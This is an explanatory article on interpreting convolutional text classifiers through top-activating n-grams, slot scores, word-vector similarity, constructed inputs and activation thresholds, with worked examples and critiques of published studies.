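# Interpreting convolutional text classifiers by top n-grams and nearest-neighbour words: how it is done and where it misleads

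## How a convolutional text classifier reaches a decision

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review, or cancer or no cancer for a pathology report. A convolutional text classifier scores short runs of consecutive words, called n-grams, and decides from the best scores. The n stands for the number of words, so "very good" is a 2-gram. The numbers that determine the scores start out largely random, and training adjusts them over many labelled examples until the classifier mostly gives the right labels. A trained classifier has several hundred thousand of these numbers, and a person can't work out how it decides by reading them one by one.

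People who want to know what a convolutional text classifier has learned often look at two lists. One gives the n-grams that score highest on each of the model's filters (its learned scoring units). The other gives the words that the model represents most similarly to a chosen word. Both lists are easy to produce, but it is also easy to read too much into them. What they can show depends on what the network computes, and in the standard design that computation is short enough to work through on paper.

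The standard design comes from Kim (2014), *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, which placed a single layer of filters on top of pretrained word vectors. With little tuning, the model improved on the best published results in four of seven benchmark tasks.

### From words to class scores

The network first replaces each word with a word vector, also called an embedding: a list of numbers that stands for the word inside the model. A filter is a set of learned weights that gives every n-gram of one fixed length a single score, and that score is the filter's activation on the n-gram. A filter for 2-grams has two slots, one for the word in each position, and each slot holds as many weights as a word vector has numbers. The slots come from Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, who used them to split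 an activation into one share per word. For a filter of width h, the activation on the n-gram that begins at word i is

a(i) = w₁·x(i) + w₂·x(i+1) + … + wₕ·x(i+h−1) + b

Here x(i) is the vector of word i, w₁ holds the weights of the first slot, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Each filter has a single bias b, which is the same for every n-gram and so never changes which n-gram has the highest activation. Each of the other terms is a slot score, the part of the activation that one word contributes.

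Suppose word vectors had only two numbers, the first for how favourable a word is and the second for whether it strengthens or negates. (The coordinates of real vectors don't have such clear meanings.) Let "very" be (0, 2), "good" (2, 0), "great" (3, 0), "bad" (−2, 0) and "not" (0, −2), and let every other word be (0, 0). Suppose also that a two-word filter with no bias has weights (0.5, 1) in its first slot and (1, 0) in its second. For "very good", the first slot gives 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2 and the second gives 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2, so the activation is 4. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

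| 2-gram | Slot score, first word | Slot score, second word | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| very great | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| very good | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| not good | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| very bad | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| not bad | −2 | −2 | −4 |

"Not good" and "very bad" both score 0, but only the slot scores show that they reach it in opposite ways. "Not bad", in the last row, gets the lowest score of the five even though it is mild praise. An activation is a sum, so "not" in the first slot subtracts two points whatever word follows, and no single filter of this kind can make "not" reverse the effect of its neighbour. For a network to treat "not bad" as praise, another filter has to give that pair a high score.

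The filter passes over the whole text. In "a very good film" it meets three 2-grams: "a very" with an activation of 0, "very good" with 4 and "good film" with 1. Max-pooling then keeps, for each filter, only the highest activation in the text. A function called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone, so the pooled value of a filter is

p = max(0, the largest a(i) in the text)

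which here is 4. Kim applied ReLU to each activation before pooling, whereas Jacovi and colleagues apply it afterwards. The result is identical, because ReLU never puts a lower score above a higher one.

Pooling reduces a text of any length to one number per filter and discards information about where in the text the n-gram appeared and how often. A review that contains "very good" five times gets the same 4 from this filter as a review that contains it once.

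The last step turns pooled values into a decision. For every class and every filter the network has an output weight, by which the filter's pooled value raises or lowers the score of that class. With m filters, the score of class c is

s(c) = W(c,1) × p₁ + W(c,2) × p₂ + … + W(c,m) × pₘ + b(c)

where b(c) is one more bias. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

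P(c) = exp(s(c)) / (sum of exp(s) over all classes)

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Suppose the example filter has an output weight of 0.5 for the class "positive" and 0 for "negative". "A very good film" then adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the positive score. Suppose also that a mirror-image filter, with slots (−0.5, 1) and (−1, 0), has a weight of 0.5 for "negative" and 0 for "positive". Its highest activation on this text is 0, so the class scores are 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", and softmax gives "positive" a probability of 0.88. On "a very bad film" the two filters' highest activations are swapped, so the probability of "negative" is 0.88.

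The same network gets "not a good film" wrong. The word "a" separates "not" from "good", so the first filter matches "a good" best, with an activation of 2, and the network outputs "positive" with a probability of 0.73. A filter three words wide could cover "not a good".

### The size of a real network

Kim used 300 filters, 100 each of widths 3, 4 and 5 words, with word vectors of 300 numbers. Every text therefore reaches the output layer as 300 pooled values. A filter of width 3 has 900 weights and one of width 5 has 1,500. Together, the filters have 360,000 weights, while the output layer has only 600 for a two-class task. In one of Kim's benchmarks, a Stanford set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the average sentence has 19 words. Ignoring padding, such a sentence contains 48 n-grams of the three lengths. The filters compute 4,800 activations on them, and pooling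 keeps 300.

Zhang and Wallace (2015) tested the effect of filter width in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners’ Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, training networks with 100 filters of a single width on another set of film-review sentences. Average accuracy was 77.85% with filters one word wide, 80.48% with three, 81.65% with seven, and 80.91% with thirty. Longer n-grams help, but a wide filter may not have learned a phrase, since filters one word wide come within four points of the best result even though they cannot register "not good" as a unit.

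During training, Kim used dropout, which sets a random half of the pooled values to zero at every step. Dropout is meant to stop filters from adapting to one another, since the network cannot rely on one particular combination of filters when half of them are regularly missing. It probably also gives some filters overlapping roles, which matters when they are inspected later.

### Why the design invites inspection

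Jacovi and colleagues point out that one can trace each pooled value back to the n-gram that produced it, and that n-grams that don't score highest on any filter have no influence on the decision. Most neural networks mix their inputs through many layers, so the values deep inside them have no obvious source in the text. Here, each pooled activation splits further into slot scores, one per word, and the output weights determine how much it contributes to each class. In the example, the positive score of 2 for "a very good film" comes from the 2-gram "very good", with each word contributing 1. This accounts for the whole score except the biases, which belong to no word, but it depends on this particular design. Jacovi and colleagues assign each filter to the class for which it has the largest output weight, and they note that this becomes much harder when the layers after pooling are not linear.

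Tracing a decision back to n-grams has limits. The output layer receives only the number 4, not the words behind it, and the pair "good great", with slot scores of 1 and 3, would produce the same number. Pooling also returns a highest activation even when nothing in the text suits the filter. In Kim's average sentence, 300 filters share 48 n-grams, so each n-gram has the highest activation on about six filters, and being selected is not unusual. Some n-grams are selected only because the others score even lower, so Jacovi and colleagues gave each filter a threshold below which they disregard its output.

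### Static and fine-tuned word vectors

The second kind of inspection concerns the word vectors and requires knowing where they came from. Kim took most of them from word2vec, a program that derives a word's vector from the words that appear near it, here in 100 billion words of Google News text. The vectors can be left unchanged while the classifier trains (static) or adjusted along with the filters (fine-tuned). Kim tried both, as well as a version that keeps a static and a fine-tuned copy of each vector and adds together each filter's results on the two copies.

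On film-review sentences, the static version reached 81.0% accuracy, the fine-tuned one 81.5% and the double one 81.1%, while a network that started from random vectors reached 76.1%. Pre-trained vectors clearly helped. The half-point gain from fine-tuning is less certain, and Kim's static version scored slightly higher on two of the seven tasks. In a slide presentation of the work, Kim judged that fine-tuning helps, "though not that much". Zhang and Wallace trained the fine-tuned network many times on these sentences and found that chance alone moved its accuracy between 80.69% and 81.56%, a wider spread than Kim's gap. But fine-tuned vectors beat static ones in all their experiments, which is better evidence than any single comparison.

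The choice between static and fine-tuned vectors matters far more for interpreting them than the half-point difference in accuracy suggests. Static vectors are the same in every classifier that uses them. They reflect the news articles word2vec was trained on and hold no information about what this classifier learned. Fine-tuned vectors reflect both the news articles and the task, in unknown proportion. Words missing from word2vec can also mislead, because they start with random vectors and a static network never updates them. In the Stanford sentences, these are 1,347 of 16,185 words.

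The usual measure of closeness between two word vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (length of u × length of v)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the example, "good" has a similarity of 1 with "great", 0 with "very" and −1 with "bad". In pre-trained word2vec vectors, however, Kim found "good" and "bad" close together. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, but length changes a filter's output, so two words with a similarity of 1 can still affect the decision differently. The example filter gives "very great" 5 and "very good" 4.

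### Present uses

Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, are now used for most work with text, but small convolutional classifiers are still used where text volume or running cost matters. *Development and Application of Deep Learning Models for Case Finding* (Toh, Kongkamol and colleagues, 2026) compared five architectures on pathology reports from a Thai hospital and found the convolutional one best or nearly best in most configurations, but did not test pre-trained transformers. It also reports that convolutional networks are part of a production system serving 19 cancer registries in the United States. *Operationalization of Machine Learning with Serverless Architecture* (Kandappareddigari, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) describes a convolutional network that the manufacturer Schneider Electric uses to assign customs codes to product descriptions. The network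 is 98% accurate, and the team expects a transformer to cost more in the long term. In *Minerva* (2026), a network with Kim's three filter widths screens reasoning texts before a language model is trained on them.

Researchers now also interpret large language models by reading the text that most activates a unit. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, call this the standard protocol for labelling features, but they dispute that such a label captures what a feature does. Features here are directions in a language model's internal state that an auxiliary network has isolated. Researchers often automate the reading too. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a language model wrote the description of a feature from the ten tokens (words or pieces of words) that activated it most and fifteen that did not activate it, each shown with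 five tokens of context on either side.

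## Listing the highest-scoring n-grams for each filter

A short program can list the highest-scoring n-grams for every filter (the filter's top list) in five steps:

1. Choose a corpus (a body of text).
2. Run it through the network and record each filter's activation on every n-gram.
3. Merge repeated n-grams and drop overlapping ones.
4. Rank the rest by activation.
5. Print the first k n-grams for each filter, with their activations and the number of times they occur.

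Most of these steps involve a choice that can change what a filter appears to detect, and published lists differ in nearly all of these choices.

### Which text to search

The same filter can appear to detect different things in different corpora, even though its score for each n-gram is the same, because a list can only contain n-grams that occur in the corpus. If a corpus consists of the remarks "very great film" and "very good film", the top two entries for the two-word example filter are "very great" (5) and "very good" (4), and a reader would probably conclude that the filter detects intensified praise. If the corpus instead consists of "great film" and the hurried note "film great", the top two entries are "film great" (3) and "great film" (1.5), which suggest plain praise.

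Held-out text, which the network did not train on, is better than training text for telling a general pattern from a memorised phrase. A filter gets its weights from the training text and may have fitted the peculiarities of a few texts in it. A list of n-grams drawn from those same texts can't show whether this has happened.

Johnson and Zhang (2014), in *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks*, searched both the training and test reviews for a network with 1,000 three-word filters that classified reviews of electronic products. In the training reviews, the n-grams that strongly activated one highly positive filter included "am extremely satisfied" and "is super fast". In the test reviews, they looked for high-scoring n-grams that had never occurred in training, even in part as word pairs. These included "am entirely satisfied" and "am exceptionally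 pleased", so the filters had learned more than a list of phrases. How often they generalise like this is unclear, because Johnson and Zhang printed only a small selection that fitted certain patterns.

Held-out text from the same source is the better default for seeing how a classifier will treat new text. Making a second list from the training text takes little extra work, and a large difference between the two lists may mean the filter has memorised phrases.

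Recent work suggests that the choice of corpus also matters for large language models. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) examined automated feature descriptions, which a second language model tests by using them to predict the feature's activations. Choices such as the corpus and the random draw of examples accounted for more of the variation in test scores than the type of network used to isolate the features. Of 300 candidate features in a small model, 258 activated at least once on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, but only 215 did so on Wikipedia, and the rest had no examples to show. A convolutional classifier is small enough to score every n-gram in a corpus, which removes the random draw, but the results still depend on which corpus is used.

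### Scoring n-grams and removing repeats

Researchers differ on which n-grams to rank. Gong and Ji (2018), in *What Does a TextCNN Learn?*, scored every n-gram in their datasets. In *FIND*, a study of how people can repair classifiers by switching filters off, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) kept only the n-grams that max-pooling had selected, which are the only ones that affect the decision.

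Scoring every n-gram or only those that max-pooling selects makes little difference at the top of the list. The n-gram with the highest activation in the corpus also has the highest activation in its own text, so pooling always selects it. An n-gram further down is missing from the pooled list only if every text that contains it also contains a higher-scoring one. In "very good cast, very great film", for example, pooling skips "very good" because "very great" scores higher. Scoring every n-gram therefore gives a fuller picture of what the filter responds to, while the pooled n-grams show what the classifier used. It is easy to score them all and print how often each one occurs and how often pooling selects it.

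Aubakirova and Bansal, in *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* (2016), listed whole texts instead of n-grams. They collected the requests to Wikipedia editors that most activated each unit of a convolutional network. The requests for one unit included "nice work so far on your rewrite" and "hey, good work on the new pages". Whole texts supply context, but the reader has to guess which words produced the activation. Printing each n-gram with the sentence around it shows both the words and their context.

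Many networks add artificial tokens, called padding, before and after a text so that the filters reach the first and last words properly. In Johnson and Zhang's network, padding and unknown words have vectors of zeros, so their slot scores are always 0. Where padding has other values, it can supply most of an n-gram's score. Jacovi and colleagues show a product review in which one filter's best match is two padding tokens followed by "my". The slot scores add up to 2.51, of which the padding contributes 2.35. It is better to label such entries clearly than to delete them, because padding marks where a text begins or ends and the classifier uses that information.

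The list should also handle unknown words the way the classifier does. Gong and Ji skipped words that were missing from the word2vec dictionary. Dropping a word that the classifier keeps can add n-grams to the list that the filter never processed. For example, dropping "a" from "not a good film" would create "not good". The list should also follow the classifier's trimming. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues cut or padded every text to 150 words, so a list for their network should not include n-grams from later in a long review.

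An n-gram has the same activation wherever it occurs, so if "very great" scored highest and occurred ten times, it would fill a top-ten list. Merging the duplicates leaves one entry with a count of 10.

Overlapping windows are harder to spot. One strong word can raise the scores of several overlapping n-grams as the filter moves past it, and these look like separate pieces of evidence. One of Gong and Ji's five-word filters has "Doodle why did Yankee Doodle" and "in the song Yankee Doodle" among its top three n-grams. They appear to come from a single question, where the last word of one is the first word of the other. The third n-gram is "make up half the Soviet". Gong and Ji concluded that the filter prefers words closely related to a nation in the last two positions, but the three n-grams probably come from only two questions. The usual remedy is to keep only the highest-scoring n-gram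 from each overlapping group. This is unnecessary for a list of pooled n-grams, because pooling takes only one n-gram per text for each filter.

Ranking n-grams by activation is simple within a single filter, but activations are not comparable across filters. A filter with larger weights produces larger activations, and the output weights can then scale them up or down.

### How many entries, and for which filters

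Published lists are short. Gong and Ji used the top three n-grams of each filter, and Jacovi and colleagues printed seven for one filter. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) reports that Kádár and colleagues (2017) read twenty contexts of five words each for every unit of a recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time. The lists rarely have a natural cutoff. Jacovi and colleagues' seven activations fall gradually from 6.42 for "still working perfect" to 5.37 for "still holding strong", and nothing suggests that the eighth would be much lower.

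A short list also tends to make a filter look more uniform than it is. Gong and Ji trained a two-layer network to sort questions into six types, such as questions about people or numbers. They assigned a filter to a type if its top three n-grams all came from questions of that type, and otherwise to "other". In the first layer, 97 of the 192 filters got a type. Requiring the top ten to match would have given a type to 97 filters at most, since the top ten include the top three. With only three n-grams to read, a pattern may also be due to chance.

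Long lists take a long time to read. For a network with 300 filters, like Kim's, listing twenty n-grams per filter produces 6,000 entries. Ten to twenty per filter seems a reasonable compromise, provided the reader fixes the number beforehand rather than stopping where the pattern looks cleanest.

If the network is small, it is best to show every filter. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used networks with only 30 filters, and in their first experiment ten crowd workers judged each filter from a word cloud of n-grams, with larger type for higher activations. A cloud can show many more n-grams than a list of five, but type size shows activations much less precisely than printed numbers.

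Larger networks have too many filters to list in full, so researchers have to choose which to show. Johnson and Zhang showed the five filters with the highest output weights for each class. A given activation of these filters changes the class score most, but they are ten out of 1,000 and probably not typical. Sajjad and colleagues report that researchers have also shortlisted units by how much their activations vary, or ignored units that never activate. A random sample is less interesting to read, but it is the right choice for a claim about the network as a whole. Choosing the lists that are easiest to read is the worst method, because almost any large network will have a few readable ones.

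van der Ben and colleagues propose a checklist for reporting this kind of work, and part of it carries over directly: the name, size and subject matter of the corpus, the number of examples, and how they were selected. For a convolutional classifier, one might add the treatment of padding and overlaps and the rule for choosing filters. Without these details, another researcher can't reproduce a list or tell how much the selection has shaped it.

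### The 288 detectors of 2014

Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2014) published lists of this kind in *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences*. Their network classified film-review sentences as positive or negative with 86.8% accuracy. Its first layer had 288 detectors, each seven words wide. For each detector, they ranked all the 7-grams in the validation and test sets by activation. They printed the top five for four detectors, which they labelled POSITIVE, NEGATIVE, 'NOT' and 'TOO'.

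The two sets contain 2,693 sentences. At the average length of 19 words, that is roughly 35,000 7-grams, of which the lists show 20. A few entries from each list give an idea of the material:

| Detector | Examples from its top five |
|---|---|
| POSITIVE | "lovely comedic moments and several fine performances"; "well written , nicely acted and beautifully" |
| NEGATIVE | "so stupid , so ill conceived ,"; ", too dull and pretentious to be" |
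| 'NOT' | "n't have any huge laughs in its"; "not a moment that is not false" |
| 'TOO' | ", too dull and pretentious to be"; "too slow , too long and too" |

These detectors are much simpler than Kim's filters. The network arranges a sentence as a matrix with one column per word and one row for each of the 48 numbers in a word vector. Each detector reads a single row. If x(r,i) is the r-th number in the vector of word i, a detector on row r computes, leaving out the bias,

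a(i) = m₁ × x(r,i) + m₂ × x(r,i+1) + … + m₇ × x(r,i+6)

with only seven weights, m₁ to m₇. A filter of Kim's type with the same width and the same word vectors would have 7 × 48 = 336. The network has six sets of 48 such detectors, one for each row, and 6 × 48 gives the 288.

Each word enters a detector as one number, so words that share this number are interchangeable. Slots with positive weights all rank the vocabulary in the same order, and slots with negative weights reverse it. The two-word example filter could not work this way, because its first slot responds mainly to strengthening words and its second only to favourable ones. A detector that used only the first number would give "very good" and "film good" the same score.

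This may explain why the lists are so repetitive. "Too" occurs ten times in the five 7-grams of the 'TOO' list, and three of the 7-grams in the 'NOT' list have a negation in both the first and the sixth position. A detector with one number per word can reach a high activation when the same extreme word fills several slots. Kim's filters can also produce repetitive lists, but they have more ways of reaching a high score, so their lists may not look like these.

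The 7-gram ", too dull and pretentious to be" appears in two of the four lists. It looks like evidence for a detector of harsh words under NEGATIVE and for a detector of one particular word under 'TOO'. All five entries under 'TOO' are criticisms, so that list alone would also support the name NEGATIVE. This is hard to settle from the network itself, because no single output weight links a detector to a class. The network adds detectors together in pairs before pooling, keeps several high values from each row and sends them through a second convolutional layer.

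Kalchbrenner and colleagues concluded that the detectors recognise patterns within n-grams that have "syntactic, semantic or structural significance". They also mention detectors for "all", "or", "with…that" and "as…as", but do not print their lists. The 20 printed 7-grams support the idea that some detectors respond to recognisable patterns, and memorised phrases are an unlikely explanation because the 7-grams come from held-out text. However, they are weak evidence about the layer as a whole, because the paper omits the lists for the other 284 detectors, gives no activations or counts for the four it prints, and gives no rule for choosing those four.

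### Constructing inputs instead of searching for them

A corpus may not contain the inputs that a unit scores highest. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes searching only the training or test set as a needless restriction. The alternative is to start from some input x and improve it repeatedly:

x ← x + η × ∂f/∂x

Here f is the unit's activation, η is a step size, and ∂f/∂x is the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the activation fastest. The network's weights stay fixed. The method suits images better than text, because slightly altered pixels still form an image, while a slightly altered word vector usually doesn't correspond to any word.

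A single convolutional filter shows the difficulty. The gradient for a slot is the slot's weights, whatever the input, so every step goes in the same direction and the activation grows without limit. If the vector's length is fixed, the highest-scoring vector points in the same direction as the weights. For the first slot of the example filter, with weights (0.5, 1), the highest-scoring vector of the same length as the vector for "very" is about (0.89, 1.79). It scores 2.24, against 2 for "very". It represents something both strengthening and favourable, and no word in the example has that vector.

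The activation of such a filter is a sum of scores, one for each word slot, so choosing the highest-scoring vocabulary word for each slot gives the highest-scoring possible n-gram. This n-gram often scores well above any in a corpus. In deeper networks, activations can't be separated by word in this way, so finding the highest-scoring input requires a search.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, developed a method for constructing 5-grams that strongly activate chosen units in a recurrent network trained on image captions. One half of the network predicted the next word and the other half predicted visual features of the image. They gave each input position a probability for every word in the vocabulary and fed the network the corresponding mixture of word vectors. During the search, they pushed the probabilities at each position towards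 a single word, and at the end they kept the most likely word. The resulting 5-grams activated their target units significantly more than the best 5-grams from the corpus did.

Comparing corpus n-grams with constructed ones can correct a misleading top list. For a unit that helped predict the word "race", the highest-scoring 5-gram in the corpus was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The constructed 5-gram, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" (the spelling comes from the network's dictionary), scored 13.32. The corpus 5-gram pointed only to horse racing, probably because captions seldom mention horses and motorcycles together. Constructed inputs for the visual half also rarely included function words such as "a" and "the", which appear in corpus n-grams because people use them in captions, even if the words don't affect the units. But the constructed input for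 a unit predicting "umbrella" was "campbell lawn raincoat under an", so "under an" does seem to matter there.

The same examples show why constructed inputs are hard to interpret. The search selects only for high activation, so it produces ungrammatical strings of words. A reader can see that "raincoat" is related to an umbrella, but has no sentence to explain "campbell", which may be a real clue or an accident of the search. Poerner and colleagues assumed that inputs that activate a unit more strongly represent it better, which is doubtful if the input is unlike anything the network will receive.

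In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) optimised a one-token input for each of 924 units in BERT, an early transformer, without requiring the input to be a real word. The mean activation was 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best real word, which is about 3% as much. But the optimised vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.124 to the nearest word, and for 99.7% of units the nearest word was not the one that activated the unit most. The nearest word is therefore a very unreliable way to interpret such a vector.

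Baeumel and colleagues take this as strong evidence that single units do not encode words. Groups of units matched words more often. When they optimised an input for the 250 units that a word activated most relative to each unit's maximum, that word was the nearest one to the optimised input in 67% of cases. They also acknowledge that the single-unit vectors may be adversarial, exploiting quirks of the network in regions that no text reaches. That possibility weakens their conclusion considerably, because the network normally receives the vectors of real words, and an activation of 42.5 on something else is weak evidence of how it handles text.

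Later methods search for text that is closer to ordinary language. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) looks for inputs that score highly and are also probable under a language model. For a unit that responds to phrases such as "for example", the search found the misspelling "exmaple" and the combination "i.e. for example", which would be rare in any corpus. However, the search is unreliable. In 60 runs on this unit, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. The search also needs more compute for every unit examined, whereas a single pass over a corpus can cover thousands of units.

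A simpler option is to try every token in the vocabulary within a few fixed contexts. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a language-model feature for which a public database held 45 example texts, dominated by the word "the". Trying the whole vocabulary revealed 22 tokens that activated the feature, none of which appeared in those examples. Together with related forms in several other languages, these tokens suggested that the feature responded to expressions of place, which the database examples had not indicated. This interpretation still needed testing.

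## What the top of the list leaves out

A list of top n-grams covers only the upper end of a filter's range, but the classifier uses the filter's pooled value on every text, including texts where no n-gram scores nearly as high. In 2018, Jacovi and colleagues examined this wider range in small networks with 10 or 50 filters, each two to four words wide, which they trained to classify reviews of films, electronic products and businesses as positive or negative.

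### Deliberate and accidental n-grams

Jacovi and colleagues call an n-gram accidental if max-pooling selects it only because no other n-gram in the text scores higher, and deliberate if its filter gives it a high score. One of their networks, with ten filters, gives a positive label to a product review that contains the phrase "nice looking and offers good protection". Six of the ten filters favour the negative class, but max-pooling still selects an n-gram for each of them. For one of the six, it selects "looking and offers", with an activation of only 1.22.

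To find the threshold that separates the two kinds, Jacovi and colleagues run the classifier over a set of texts. For each text they record the filter's pooled value p and whether the network predicted the filter's class identity, their term for the class with its largest output weight. The purity of a threshold t is

purity(t) = (texts with p ≥ t for which the network predicts the filter's class) / (all texts with p ≥ t)

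The filter's threshold is the lowest t with a high enough purity. In their experiments, a purity of 0.75 worked well.

Suppose a positive filter has pooled values of 5, 4, 3.5, 3, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0 on eight reviews, and the network predicts "positive" for all except those with values of 3, 1.5 and 0.

| Threshold | Reviews at or above it | Of these, predicted positive | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 | 0.63 |
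| 1 | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

The threshold is 2, and the three values below it count as accidental. Purity does not rise steadily with the threshold, so choosing the lowest threshold that gives sufficient purity is only a rule of thumb.

Jacovi and colleagues checked whether low values matter by setting every pooled value below its filter's threshold to zero. This removed about 44% of the values in the film-review network, and accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its values, and the network evidently worked without it. The film data set has only about 10,000 reviews, so that filter's threshold probably depends on a single review.

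This result makes it reasonable to ignore low activations when explaining the network's decisions. It is weaker evidence that the thresholds are in the right places. Purity compares a filter with the network's own predictions, which depend on all the filters. Suppose a filter responds to a neutral phrase that is common in favourable reviews, while other filters respond to the praise itself. The first filter can have high purity even if its output weights are close to zero.

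Jacovi and colleagues do not report the effect of removing a random 44% of the pooled values. That comparison matters because some networks tolerate losing many of these values. Kim's network, for example, was trained with a random half of its pooled values removed at every step. Accuracy can also stay stable while individual predictions change, if about as many reviews go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Counting the changed predictions would be a stricter test.

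The meaning of a purity of 0.75 also depends on the mix of classes. The film reviews are half positive and half negative, so a filter unrelated to the decision would have a purity of about 0.5. If a network labels 80% of texts negative, a negative filter can have a purity of 0.8 at a threshold of zero, which discards nothing. A filter for the rarer class may not reach 0.75 at any useful threshold. Jacovi and colleagues note that the right purity level depends on the model and the data, and that each filter agrees less with the final prediction as the number of filters grows. A level that suits a small network could therefore discard much more in one with 300 filters.

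Class identity is also a simplification. In a two-class network, a filter's effect depends on the difference between its two output weights. A filter with weights of 0.31 and 0.30 is assigned to a class even though it has almost no influence on the prediction. It helps to print this difference next to the filter's threshold.

### Slot scores and n-grams that never occur

Even the n-grams at the top of a list rarely reach the highest score that the filter's weights allow. For one filter of the product-review network, the highest-scoring n-gram in the corpus is "still working perfect", with slot scores of 1.58, 1.22 and 3.62, for a total of 6.42. Choosing the highest-scoring word for each slot would give "saves delight invaluable", which scores 9.0.

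The best naturally occurring n-gram scored 30% less than the best possible one, averaged over all filters. Among the nine filters that Jacovi and colleagues show, the gap ranges from 18% for a filter that responds to "a mediocre product" to 40% for one that responds to "one little hitch".

The highest-scoring words in each slot of the "still working perfect" filter are a strange mixture:

| Rank | First slot | Second slot | Third slot |
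|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | saves (2.52) | delight (2.29) | invaluable (4.19) |
| 2 | crt (2.10) | holding (1.81) | perfect (3.62) |
| 3 | beginner (2.09) | welcome (1.80) | cm (3.61) |
| 4 | mics (2.08) | dhcp (1.72) | pleasant (3.38) |
| 5 | genius (2.07) | completely (1.64) | simplicity (3.14) |
| 6 | final (2.01) | cradle (1.56) | england (3.09) |
| 7 | works (1.91) | well-made (1.51) | daily (3.04) |

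Only four of these 21 words ("works", "holding", "invaluable" and "perfect") fill the same slot in any of the filter's seven highest-scoring n-grams. The others can have high scores without affecting which n-grams max-pooling selects. During training, an n-gram affects a filter's weights only if max-pooling selects it. If "crt", a type of screen, rarely appears before words that score well in the other two slots, its n-grams are rarely selected. Training then rarely corrects its score, which Jacovi and colleagues describe as essentially random. The same probably applies to "cm", which scores almost as high as "perfect" in the third slot.

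Ranking the words in each slot is quicker than ranking n-grams, but it would give a badly misleading description of what the filter detects in real reviews. A text that happened to combine the top-ranked words from each slot would still activate the filter strongly. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that someone could mislead a classifier by inserting a few such odd n-grams, though they did not try it.

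They consider two explanations for the gap. A filter may respond to several kinds of n-gram that depend on different slots, or a slot may serve mainly to rule out certain words. Some gap would exist even if neither were true, because a corpus contains only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion 3-grams, and most of them, like "saves delight invaluable", are not English. The gap is therefore weak evidence for either explanation, and each needs separate evidence.

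### Several patterns in one filter

To look for several kinds of n-gram, Jacovi and colleagues grouped the n-grams above a filter's threshold by their slot scores. Each 3-gram becomes a point with three coordinates, one per slot. They used mean shift, which repeatedly moves each point to the average of the points around it and then clusters the points that end up in the same place. Mean shift does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance, but the result depends on the size of the neighbourhood used for averaging.

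For one filter in the business-review network, the method found two clusters, with 83% and 17% of the n-grams. These are some of the highest-scoring n-grams in each:

| N-gram | First slot | Second slot | Third slot | Activation | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was super intriguing | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 | 10.01 | larger |
| am so grateful | 2.59 | 3.27 | 4.07 | 9.93 | larger |
| a well oiled | 0.75 | 3.06 | 4.84 | 8.65 | larger |
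| go wrong bringing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.81 | 9.90 | smaller |
| go wrong when | 3.97 | 4.12 | −0.40 | 7.69 | smaller |

In the larger cluster, most of the activation comes from an intensifying adverb and a word of praise in the second and third slots. In the smaller one, nearly all of it comes from "go wrong" in the first two slots. The top three n-grams that Jacovi and colleagues print for this filter all belong to the larger cluster, so a list of three, like those of Gong and Ji, would have left out "go wrong".

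A positive filter responds to "go wrong", an apparently negative phrase that in these reviews overwhelmingly occurs in "can't go wrong" or "won't go wrong". When "go" is in the first slot, the negation is just outside the n-gram, so the reader can see it only in the surrounding sentence.

In 2020, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues asked people which class a filter's word cloud suggested, and treated a mismatch with the class that its output weights support as a flaw in the model. But with "go wrong", the mismatch comes from the reader's lack of context, and the filter is useful. It stays useful only while reviewers keep using the phrase in this way, because "where did they go wrong?" would activate it just as strongly.

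Two patterns can share a filter because their words rarely appear together. The slot scores add up, so "go wrong intriguing" would score 13.93, well above anything in the table, but people don't write that phrase. For this filter, at least, having two patterns explains part of the gap between the scores of n-grams that occur and the scores that are possible.

It is less clear how common such filters are. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg say that filters often detect several distinct families of n-grams, but they print the clusters of only one filter and do not count how many filters detect more than one family. In the notes to their code, they warn that "clustering is not an exact science". The method compares slot scores, not meanings, so two unrelated phrases can land in the same cluster if their scores follow the same pattern across slots, while "am very satisfied" and "very satisfied with"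 may land in different clusters because the important words are in different slots.

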